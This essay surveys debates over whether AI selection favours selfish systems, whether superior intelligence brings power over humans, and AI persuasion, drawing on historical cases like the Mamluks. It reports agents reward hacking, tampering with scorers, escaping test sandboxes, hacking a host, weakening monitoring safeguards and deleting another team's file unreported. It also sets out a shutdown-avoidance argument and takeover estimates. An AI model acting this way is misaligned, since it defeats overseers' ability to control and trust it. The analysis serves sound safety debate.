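*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, argues that tests of increasingly complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers judge the system by its outward behaviour. Rare failures are then easy to miss. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A developer who tries it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will fail this way about a hundred times a day. The developer can retrain the model afterwards if the damage is visible and reversible.

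People can also tell an AI system what they want. No brain could represent the aim of spreading its genes until biologists worked out what genes were, so evolution had to rely on proxies. Language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous record of human wishes and judgements. Estep (2026) goes further in *Instrumental succession*, saying that leading models are already largely aligned with actual human values because their training data is full of them.

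That advantage is real but easy to overrate, because understanding an aim does not make anyone adopt it. Biologists know what natural selection favours, yet they do not try to have as many children as they can. Similarly, a model may be able to explain well what its users want and still act on whatever its training rewarded.

Genes have one advantage over humans in this comparison, because evolution removes brains that fail their genes badly enough. Nothing guarantees that AI systems that fail humans will disappear in the same way. Whether they do depends on what determines which AI systems spread.

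### Hendrycks on competition and selfish AI

Several kinds of selection shape an AI system. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The developer chooses which version to release, and customers choose which products to pay for. If the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can be downloaded, anyone with suitable computers can modify and copy the model.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that these filters together amount to natural selection and will tend to favour selfish AI. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and spread better than others, and later generations must resemble the ones they came from. AI systems meet all three, since there are many models, some win more users than others, and developers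 build new models from successful old ones.

He then imagines companies giving AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, together with limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. This agent has every option the law-abiding agent has, plus illegal ones. It may seldom break the law, but it will do better whenever breaking the law gives it an advantage. Other companies copy the less scrupulous company or lose business to it. By the same reasoning, agents that deceive people, gain influence or make themselves hard to switch off will do better than agents that don't. A human generation takes decades, but Hendrycks thinks many generations of AI could pass in minutes once AI systems develop their successors.

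The argument is strongest where cheating is hard to detect. Extra options are worth nothing to an agent that is likely to be caught and fined more than it gains. They can even be a handicap if customers can tell the two agents apart, because few people would give their bank details to an agent that steals whenever it can get away with it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) uses "selfish" in an unusually wide sense, for traits that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. An AI system that helps people build cleverer and less understandable successors has behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it wants nothing for itself.

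### The reply that AI is domesticated

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, which poodles also meet. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection that covers animal breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Blind selection usually produces creatures that fight for food and resist being killed. Breeders can produce the opposite by killing dogs that attack people or refusing to breed from them, so in most breeds meekness has helped dogs to leave descendants.

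A population is domesticated, in their sense, when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Current AI is fully domesticated because developers decide which models to build, keep and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

AI has since taken over much of the work of building AI. Estep cites Anthropic's figure that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's argument less than one might expect, because they thought that who selects among new variants matters more than who supplies them. People at Anthropic still decide which model to release, but they are choosing among designs that are less and less their own.

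Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that such systems would have the traits their breeders wanted.

Boudry and Friederich answer the point about competition by comparing AI with two other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators set standards. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competing operators would neglect safety. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it has far more uses and its makers do not fully understand how it works. They still see no reason why this difficulty should favour a drive for dominance in AI.

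Aviation illustrates what has to be in place: crashes are public, investigators establish the cause, and the victims include the customers. Even so, Boeing sold the 737 MAX without telling pilots about a system that brought down two of the planes. Bad advice from an AI system is usually much harder to trace than a crash. The person who receives it may like it and never find out that it was bad.

Flattery is a case of this kind. In the 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that the pressure to make AI obedient and helpful produces systems that are sometimes annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. This is evidence of domestication, as Boudry says, but hardly anyone set out to make AI flatter people. Developers wanted helpful answers and selected for answers that people liked, which was only a proxy for helpfulness.

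The two sides also mean different things by selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call an agent selfish only if its unconditional goals include its own survival, and perhaps its own reproduction. They make a good case that breeding by humans will not produce such an agent by default. But their argument hardly applies to selfishness in Hendrycks's wider sense. A perfectly obliging AI system could still gain influence at humans' expense because people kept choosing it.

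Estep doubts that the usual forces of natural selection act much on AI, but says an AI system doesn't need a survival instinct if its owners protect it from attack, buy it more computers and energy, and keep improving it. The system benefits as if it had wanted this help, even though its owners act for their own reasons.

### Boudry and his critics in 2026

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who later wrote the reply about "phenotypic" testing, published a warning about AI that can evolve. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. This resembles Boudry and Friederich's earlier distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but the two groups disagree about how safe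 breeder scenarios are and how near ecosystem scenarios are.

Müller and his co-authors think farm animals are a misleading precedent. Farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which didn't affect whether they could control a cow. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their worry that developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets humans control other animals. Boudry answers that for decades programmers have selected chess computers for ability. The programs now far outplay any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before.

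The chess example shows that skill does not automatically bring a wish to dominate. It shows much less about control, because a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that can write software and log in to servers has many more ways to cause trouble, whether or not it wants to dominate.

The critics also object that nobody controls the breeding. Once a model is free to download, hobbyists, companies and criminals can make their own versions and select for whatever they like, including the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that domestication has normally worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices, which produced a great variety of breeds rather than a single dangerous one. If criminals breed AI for crime, he adds, the harm comes from the criminals' aims.

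He is probably right that many breeders with different tastes will not all converge on power-hungry AI. But variety gives little protection if a single escaped strain can do great damage. Müller and his co-authors compare the problem to antibiotic resistance. Any imperfect attempt to wipe out a self-copying AI system would spare the copies that were best at evading it, and those would produce the next generation.

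Boudry accepts this, and thinks it plausible that self-copying AI will get loose, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems hunting the feral ones. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, he argues, and predators rarely eat all their prey. He notes in a footnote that humans are an exception, since they drove several large animal species to extinction. He thinks feral AI would be different because it would face domesticated AI as well as humans. Defenders of the second-species argument regard those extinctions as the most relevant case.

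In July, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a short version of Boudry's criticisms with a reply from Müller and colleagues. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and others in which the systems did so by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution, but say that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until it has measurable thresholds.

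Boudry's response in *What Does AI Want?* depends on what it takes to have an interest in something. He gives the example of a moth whose wing markings fool predators. The moth has no idea what it is doing, but its genes have an interest in the result, because moths that fool predators leave more young. A chatbot that tells a user something false has no such interest, because whether the user believes it makes no difference to how many copies of the chatbot there will be. Boudry concludes that current models show only the appearance of deception, which they have picked up from human writing. He also compares testing AI by its outward behaviour to breeding, which people managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

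This describes a finished model fairly well, but it leaves out training. When a model earns a high score by fooling whatever scores it, training strengthens the tendencies that led it to do so. Training changes the model's internal settings, not its number of descendants, so it is closer to an animal learning from a reward than to a species evolving. It can still teach a model to deceive, even one that has not gone feral.

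Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

### Cheating for the score

Developers train many AI agents by rewarding them for high scores on tasks. The score is a proxy for doing the task properly, and an agent that gets a high score without doing so is said to be reward hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. One of Boudry's readers cited the incident against him, arguing that an agent needs no malice to act against people, only great competence at pursuing its goal.

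The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models do this kind of thing on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent was asked to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

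OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), models with downloadable weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

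Boudry could reasonably claim the low figures as a success for domestication. Developers and their customers dislike cheating, and the companies that seem to have worked hardest to prevent it have nearly eliminated it from these scenarios. The high figures are harder for him to explain, because people also bred and released the models that cheat in half their runs, which are evidently still worth selling.

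Harder tests give more worrying results. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five of the leading models tested did so, though the institute had not prompted any of them to cheat. When testers asked the models about it afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the automated monitor that read each model's reasoning and actions may have missed some cases. The finding doesn't contradict Gray Swan's low rates, because it means only that each model cheated at least some of the time. But it suggests that a model's record on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to what it will do when the task is very hard and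 a forbidden shortcut is available.

### How closely this resembles the proxy problem in brains

An agent that tampers with its scorer is acting much like a person who uses an artificial sweetener. Evolution made sweetness rewarding because it usually came with sugar, and training rewards a high score because it usually comes with doing the task well. The person and the agent each found a way to get the reward without the thing it usually came with. More ability makes this easier, since people needed chemistry to separate sweetness from sugar and an agent needs some programming skill to find a flaw in a scoring system.

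The agent that deleted another team's file fits the pattern less well. It freed up space, as instructed. Its mistake was to ignore something the people involved would have taken for granted, as an airline's agent does when it improves punctuality by padding the timetable. Gray Swan's rates combine both sorts of behaviour, so they don't cleanly measure how often agents pursue a score for its own sake.

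The tests also don't show what, if anything, the agents want. A person's liking for sweet things lasts a lifetime and affects what she does in many situations, whereas an agent might cheat only because a particular task made cheating easy. There is some evidence that cheating can be part of a broader tendency. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways.

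People can also notice when an agent cheats and act on it, whereas genes could never notice contraception or act on it. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent shows how much a developer's choices may matter, although the models also differ in many other ways.

Cheating could also spread without reproduction if AI agents that work together copy one another's shortcuts. Boudry and Friederich note that evolution becomes less Darwinian when traits pass between peers rather than from parent to offspring, which they take as one reason to doubt that AI will evolve as animals do. It is a weaker reason to stop worrying about cheating, because small families also spread largely by example, within a few generations, before human genes had time to respond. Developers can respond much faster than genes, but they would have to notice the first few cheats before a network of agents had copied them.

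## Whether greater intelligence brings power over humans

An AI agent that stops serving its makers threatens their power only if they can't stop it. At present, a developer who catches an agent cheating can retrain it or switch it off. Some people think this will change once AI is much more intelligent than humans, because they believe intelligence gave humans control over other animals. Their critics point out that the most intelligent people are seldom in charge.

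### The second-species argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves. He calls this the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Humans became more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide to do with forests, although few people wish gorillas harm.

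Katja Grace and two colleagues set out the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. When people and other animals want the same land, people tend to get it because they are more cognitively capable. If another "species" with greater cognitive abilities appears, humans will therefore lose control over the future. The last step in the argument is that AI will become that species.

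Richard Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), adds conditions that the short version leaves out. The AI systems must act autonomously in pursuit of large-scale goals, and those goals must conflict with what people want. He also expects AI to overtake people at the particular kinds of tasks that people rely on to maintain and exert control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith often uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, but he calls it "very far from airtight".

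The argument that advanced AI would displace humans from power depends mostly on the claim that intelligence put humans in control. If the real cause was something that AI lacks, an AI more intelligent than humans would not necessarily gain the control they have now.

Numbers are the easiest alternative explanation to rule out, because ants vastly outnumber people. Small bands of hunters also probably helped wipe out mammoths and many other large animals, although researchers still argue about how much the climate contributed.

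Culture is a stronger candidate than individual intelligence for explaining human power. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 paper by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, argues that individual intelligence has not limited what humanity can achieve since people developed language. Newton was not cleverer than Archimedes, but he lived later and had more to build on. By Barak and Edelman's figures, the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, though people still have the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

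This is a good point about humans, but culture would do little to protect them from AI. A gorilla in a library learns nothing from the books, because culture gives power only to those intelligent enough to use it. Large models have also absorbed much of human culture in training, and a developer can copy what one model has learned into thousands of others. The point does matter for a single clever machine, which would face a whole society with its institutions and tools, as a clever individual does today.

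Grace and her colleagues list two other objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. Elephants and moths want few of the same things, so they are a poor test. The calculator is a better objection because it shows that "cognitive abilities" is too broad. By Ngo's standard, the mathematical proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about AI's power. It would matter more if AI became better than people at winning allies, running organisations, breaking into computers or noticing a threat.

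### Intelligence and the wish to rule

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thinks humans are in control because they want to be. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports a post in which he says AI will undoubtedly surpass people in every domain, but humans will still be the "apex species" that sets the agenda. He thinks the drive to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, and that the smartest person in a company is not automatically the boss. In his view, people would set the goals of AI systems and design them to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

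In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence, like horns and claws, is a means of reaching goals and does not supply the goals. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them win status and reproduce, so people have come to associate intelligence with dominance. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because the strongest get to mate. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, Zador and LeCun argue, but AI systems never went through natural selection and don't need such an instinct.

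Intelligence does not by itself create a desire to rule, but LeCun's comparison of AI with staff is less reassuring. A brilliant employee does not take over the firm partly because she doesn't want to, but also because the owner can dismiss her, the bank will not accept her signature and the police will come if she refuses to leave. These protections work even if the owner is much less intelligent than she is. LeCun's comparison assumes that they would also work against AI.

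Russell replied, in an online exchange with LeCun and Zador in 2019, that an agent can have a reason to resist control without any instinct to do so. Suppose a robot's only reward is 1 point for delivering a cup of coffee. With probability *p*, somebody will switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables that person. It can expect 1 − *p* points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. It will therefore press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though it has no hatred or desire for power. An agent has a similar reason to acquire money, computers and access, because they help with almost any goal.

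LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build such a machine without safeguards in its objective. In the example, a designer could subtract *c* points for disabling a person. The robot would then press the button only if *p* were greater than *c*, so a penalty of 10 points would always prevent it from doing so. But the penalty covers only the actions the designer thought of. The robot might lock a door instead, or wait until the person was asleep. Designers can penalize these too, but a more intelligent robot will find more ways around the penalties.

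An agent can gather money without gaining what Bales calls power *over* people. It does gain that power if it makes itself hard to stop, because being able to stop an agent is part of having effective control over it.

Both sides could cite events in 2026. Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026) reports that in October LeCun blamed the year's rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that California is suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments.

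A gap in the sandbox let the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July get out, but their goal explains why they used it. They were looking for the answers to a test, and that mundane goal was enough to make them seek access that nobody had given them, as Russell predicted, though on a small scale. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. This alone does not show that the agents were trying to avoid being stopped, but it did make people less able to notice when something was wrong.

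### Would a more intelligent planner win?

An AI system that wanted to resist people would also need to be able to win. Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build an AI system that is far better than people in many fields and could have its own plans lasting years. They argue that it still wouldn't beat humans, because humans would have AI too.

They divide work by how soon anyone can judge it. They call the goal of a bridge design or a piece of software short-term, because people can test the result on its own merits. A company's strategy for the next decade has a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that it was good until they have tried it. They think AI's advantage will lie mostly in short-term work, and that systems built for such work will not plan to take over the world. In their thought experiment, a firm with a human chief executive and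 AI engineers and advisers competes with a firm made up entirely of AI. For humans to lose control, the all-AI firm would have to be much stronger, which means that AI with long-term goals would have to far outperform people who use AI with short-term goals.

They doubt this partly because extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. Powerful computers greatly improve weather forecasts for the next few days, but nobody can do much better than the seasonal average several months ahead. If politics and markets are similar, even a vastly more intelligent strategist would soon reach the limit of what anyone can predict.

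Barak and Edelman also look at who leads human organisations, using Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Doctors averaged 1.2, although the chief executives earned three times as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

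The Swedish figures are good evidence that qualities other than intelligence matter among humans. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the gap in intelligence between a mayor and a doctor is small compared with the gap between either of them and a gorilla. Boards and voters also choose leaders they trust, but someone who takes control without asking does not need their trust.

The argument from the weather has a different weakness, which is that quick reactions are an advantage when long plans are unreliable. If neither of two generals can foresee the course of a battle, the one who gets reports within seconds will usually beat the one who waits for them until evening. An AI system might never need a ten-year plan if it could make a new plan every minute. A reader of the essay added that Barak and Edelman have to show that no long-range strategy would work, since such a system needs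 only one that does.

Their last main reason is that it is hard to train a system that gets a reward only after a long series of steps. If any step may lead to a dead end, the system will seldom get far enough to learn anything. With a 1 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, it reaches the end of 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time, but the end of 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding progress along the way, but then somebody has to know what progress looks like, which is easier when the task is to write a computer program than when it is to make a nation prosperous.

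### Capability and power

Barak and Edelman assume that the AI system has long-term goals and ask whether it would win. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) ask how it would gain any power. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A model might be able to run a country's electricity grid very well, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it.

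Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make AI safe by stopping capable systems from becoming powerful. They favour ordinary engineering methods such as monitoring, audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. Other people often try instead to ensure that even a very powerful system would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, so they accept that its effects could be enormous. They expect these effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly, and they expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

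The distinction between capability and power explains why being able to prove a famous theorem doesn't put a model in charge of anything. But people and companies decide whether to give a system power, and they usually do so because it is capable. A company gives an agent access to its accounts because the agent is good at accounting. Some capabilities also let a system gain power without permission. A system that is good at breaking into computers can obtain access that its owners meant to withhold, as the agents that hacked Hugging Face did.

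A critic similarly objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor claim AI's effects arrive gradually and conclude from this that AI resembles earlier technologies, when the effects may be gradual only at first. Another critic, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of a chief executive's decisions. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, and the critic asks what would be left for brains to do this time. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer "controlling the AI", which again raises Bainbridge's doubts about asking people to supervise a machine that decides better than they do.

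### How far AI has got with longer tasks

If Barak and Edelman are right, AI should do best on short tasks with clear feedback and much worse as tasks get longer. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the best recent figures, from the company's own researchers. Between March and October, the estimated rate at which OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help doubled on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, EconoTimes reports.

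Longer tasks are still harder, as Barak and Edelman would expect, but the agents improved on them relative to shorter ones, at least in this range. In March their success rate on the longer tasks was 57 per cent of their rate on the shorter ones, and by October it was 76 per cent. Better agents may not be the only reason, because researchers may have changed the tasks they assigned.

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. The agents were much better at watching training runs for problems than at writing code to run finished models. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that clear feedback is what counts, since people can test such code by running it.

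None of these tasks comes close to a strategy lasting years. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI itself maintains that "humans are still central to AI development". The figures also don't show where the improvement will stop. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

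In a hypothetical survey, OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. Such dependence could give the agents power, though they have not tried to exploit it. An employer who would give up 40 per cent of the staff to keep one worker would find it very hard to dismiss that worker.

### Persuasion

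An AI system could gain power by persuading people, without having to break into anything or defeat anyone. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and remarked that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows why. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted more precisely that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

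In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against highly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

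Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters. The AI systems wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was well, whether or not the claims were true. So the AI seems to have won mainly by saying more, rather than through superhuman insight into people, but this advantage is just as useful to someone who wants to persuade millions.

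In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a professional canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. This is evidence against the view that AI could not beat professionals at persuading people to give something up. It has little bearing on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though, because people often give small sums to charity willingly.

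The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first.

These participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot and had American voters use it for four weeks to build their trust in it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone from the state, whenever the subject could come up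 naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and hidden persuasion by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

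The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and when too few mentions appeared, they added a news story and suggested topics about the economy. Even so, 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. The mentions also had to be discreet, so the chatbot could raise the subject only in passing and at most once a session.

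This is reassuring about a chatbot that tries to steer a whole electorate in secret, but less so about AI advisers. The imagined prime minister asks her AI system about the very policies on which it could mislead her, and she expects it to argue for a recommendation, so the obstacle that protected the American voters would not protect her. She would have other protections, such as ministers who disagree and an interest in getting the answer right, but neither study tested people in her position.

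In both studies, people told the AI what to argue for. The studies measured the AI's capability, and for now the power that comes with it belongs to whoever writes the instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this power could go to the richest users, or to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for.

### When servants have displaced their masters

Rulers have always relied on people abler than themselves, so history offers some evidence about how such arrangements turn out. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson asked what economists' work on principals and agents implies for AI. A manager who alone knows the size of an estate's harvest can under-report it and keep the difference, which economists call an agency rent. Hanson saw nothing in this work to suggest that the principal's losses become catastrophic as agents become more intelligent. He imagined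 a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing somebody to manage the family fortune. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with a more capable manager.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson followed this up in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and found that the principal-agent literature settles little. Its models rarely include an agent far more intelligent than its principal, and they usually assume that someone will enforce the contract between them.

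The safety of Hanson's child depends on the second assumption. A court will act if the manager steals, almost regardless of how brilliant the manager is. The child would be much less safe if the manager also commanded the soldiers and appointed the judges.

The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, lost power to their mayors of the palace. The mayors began as heads of the royal household. Several kings came to the throne as children, and the mayors governed for them, handed out land in their name and led their armies. Nobles who wanted land learned to follow the mayor. Einhard, writing in the following century, said the last kings had little left but their title and long hair, and gave ambassadors the answers that others had taught them. Einhard served the family that replaced the kings, so he had a motive to exaggerate.

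The title protected the kings for decades after they had lost effective control. In the middle of the seventh century, a mayor called Grimoald put his own son on the throne, and his enemies had him killed. Charles Martel was strong enough to rule without a king from 737 until his death in 741, but he never took the crown. His son Pippin took it in 751, once he had the pope's support too. According to the Frankish annals, he had asked the pope whether it was right for kings to have no power, and the pope said it was better to give the title to the man who had the power. The last Merovingian king went to a monastery.

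In Egypt the end came much faster. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built his army around Mamluks, slave soldiers bought as boys, mostly from the Turkish peoples north of the Black Sea. They had no family or land in Egypt, so he could expect them to depend on him and be loyal. He died in November 1249, during a French invasion. The Mamluks then defeated the French and captured their king. The sultan's son, Turanshah, began to give positions to his own followers. Chroniclers describe him drunkenly slicing the tops off candles and promising to treat the Mamluks the same way. They killed him in May 1250, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

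The mayors and the Mamluks won because they controlled the force that their masters would have needed to dismiss them. They did not need to be cleverer than their masters. Al-Salih's training seems to have made the Mamluks loyal to him, but that loyalty did not extend to his heir. They turned on the heir when he threatened their position, which is closer to the behavior of Russell's coffee robot than to the urge to dominate that LeCun describes.

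Armed servants do not always replace their masters. The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' corps of slave soldiers, deposed several sultans and killed Osman II in 1622, but each time they put another member of the same family on the throne. Mahmud II was able to destroy the corps in 1826 because he had loyal artillery units that the Janissaries did not control.

These are a few cases, and thousands of other capable servants never rebelled, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely displacement is. But they suggest watching how AI systems are checked. A company that uses AI agents to write its code, and other copies of the same model to check that code, is like a ruler who relies on one corps of soldiers to guard against that same corps. The comparison has limits, since Pippin had a family to promote and the Mamluks could feed and arm themselves, whereas AI systems still depend on human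 labour.

### What experts expected in late 2026

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth, as humans are today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

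A few days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of takeover in the coming year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them down. Without a slowdown, he saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year.

These estimates show how strongly he links intelligence to power. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, then a takeover risk above 10 per cent and a one in three chance of superintelligence imply that superintelligence would lead to takeover within months more than 30 per cent of the time. That is a very high figure, though it leaves room for superintelligence to arrive without taking over that year. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for humans to compete with or control.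 If so, the difficulty of learning long-term strategy, which Barak and Edelman point to, would give humans little protection.

These are one person's estimates, and he stressed that he was not speaking for the board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of recent mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems had helped to change the board member's mind. Those results are strong evidence about intelligence but, as the calculator objection suggests, only indirect evidence about power. More directly, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both companies' systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If such people can get in, Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to keep capable systems away from power needs much better security.

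Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the platform in Toronto, was also alarmed. He warned that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

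LeCun, who now runs a company developing a different kind of AI, told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports his argument that current AI is not intelligent enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, so no AI with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule people.

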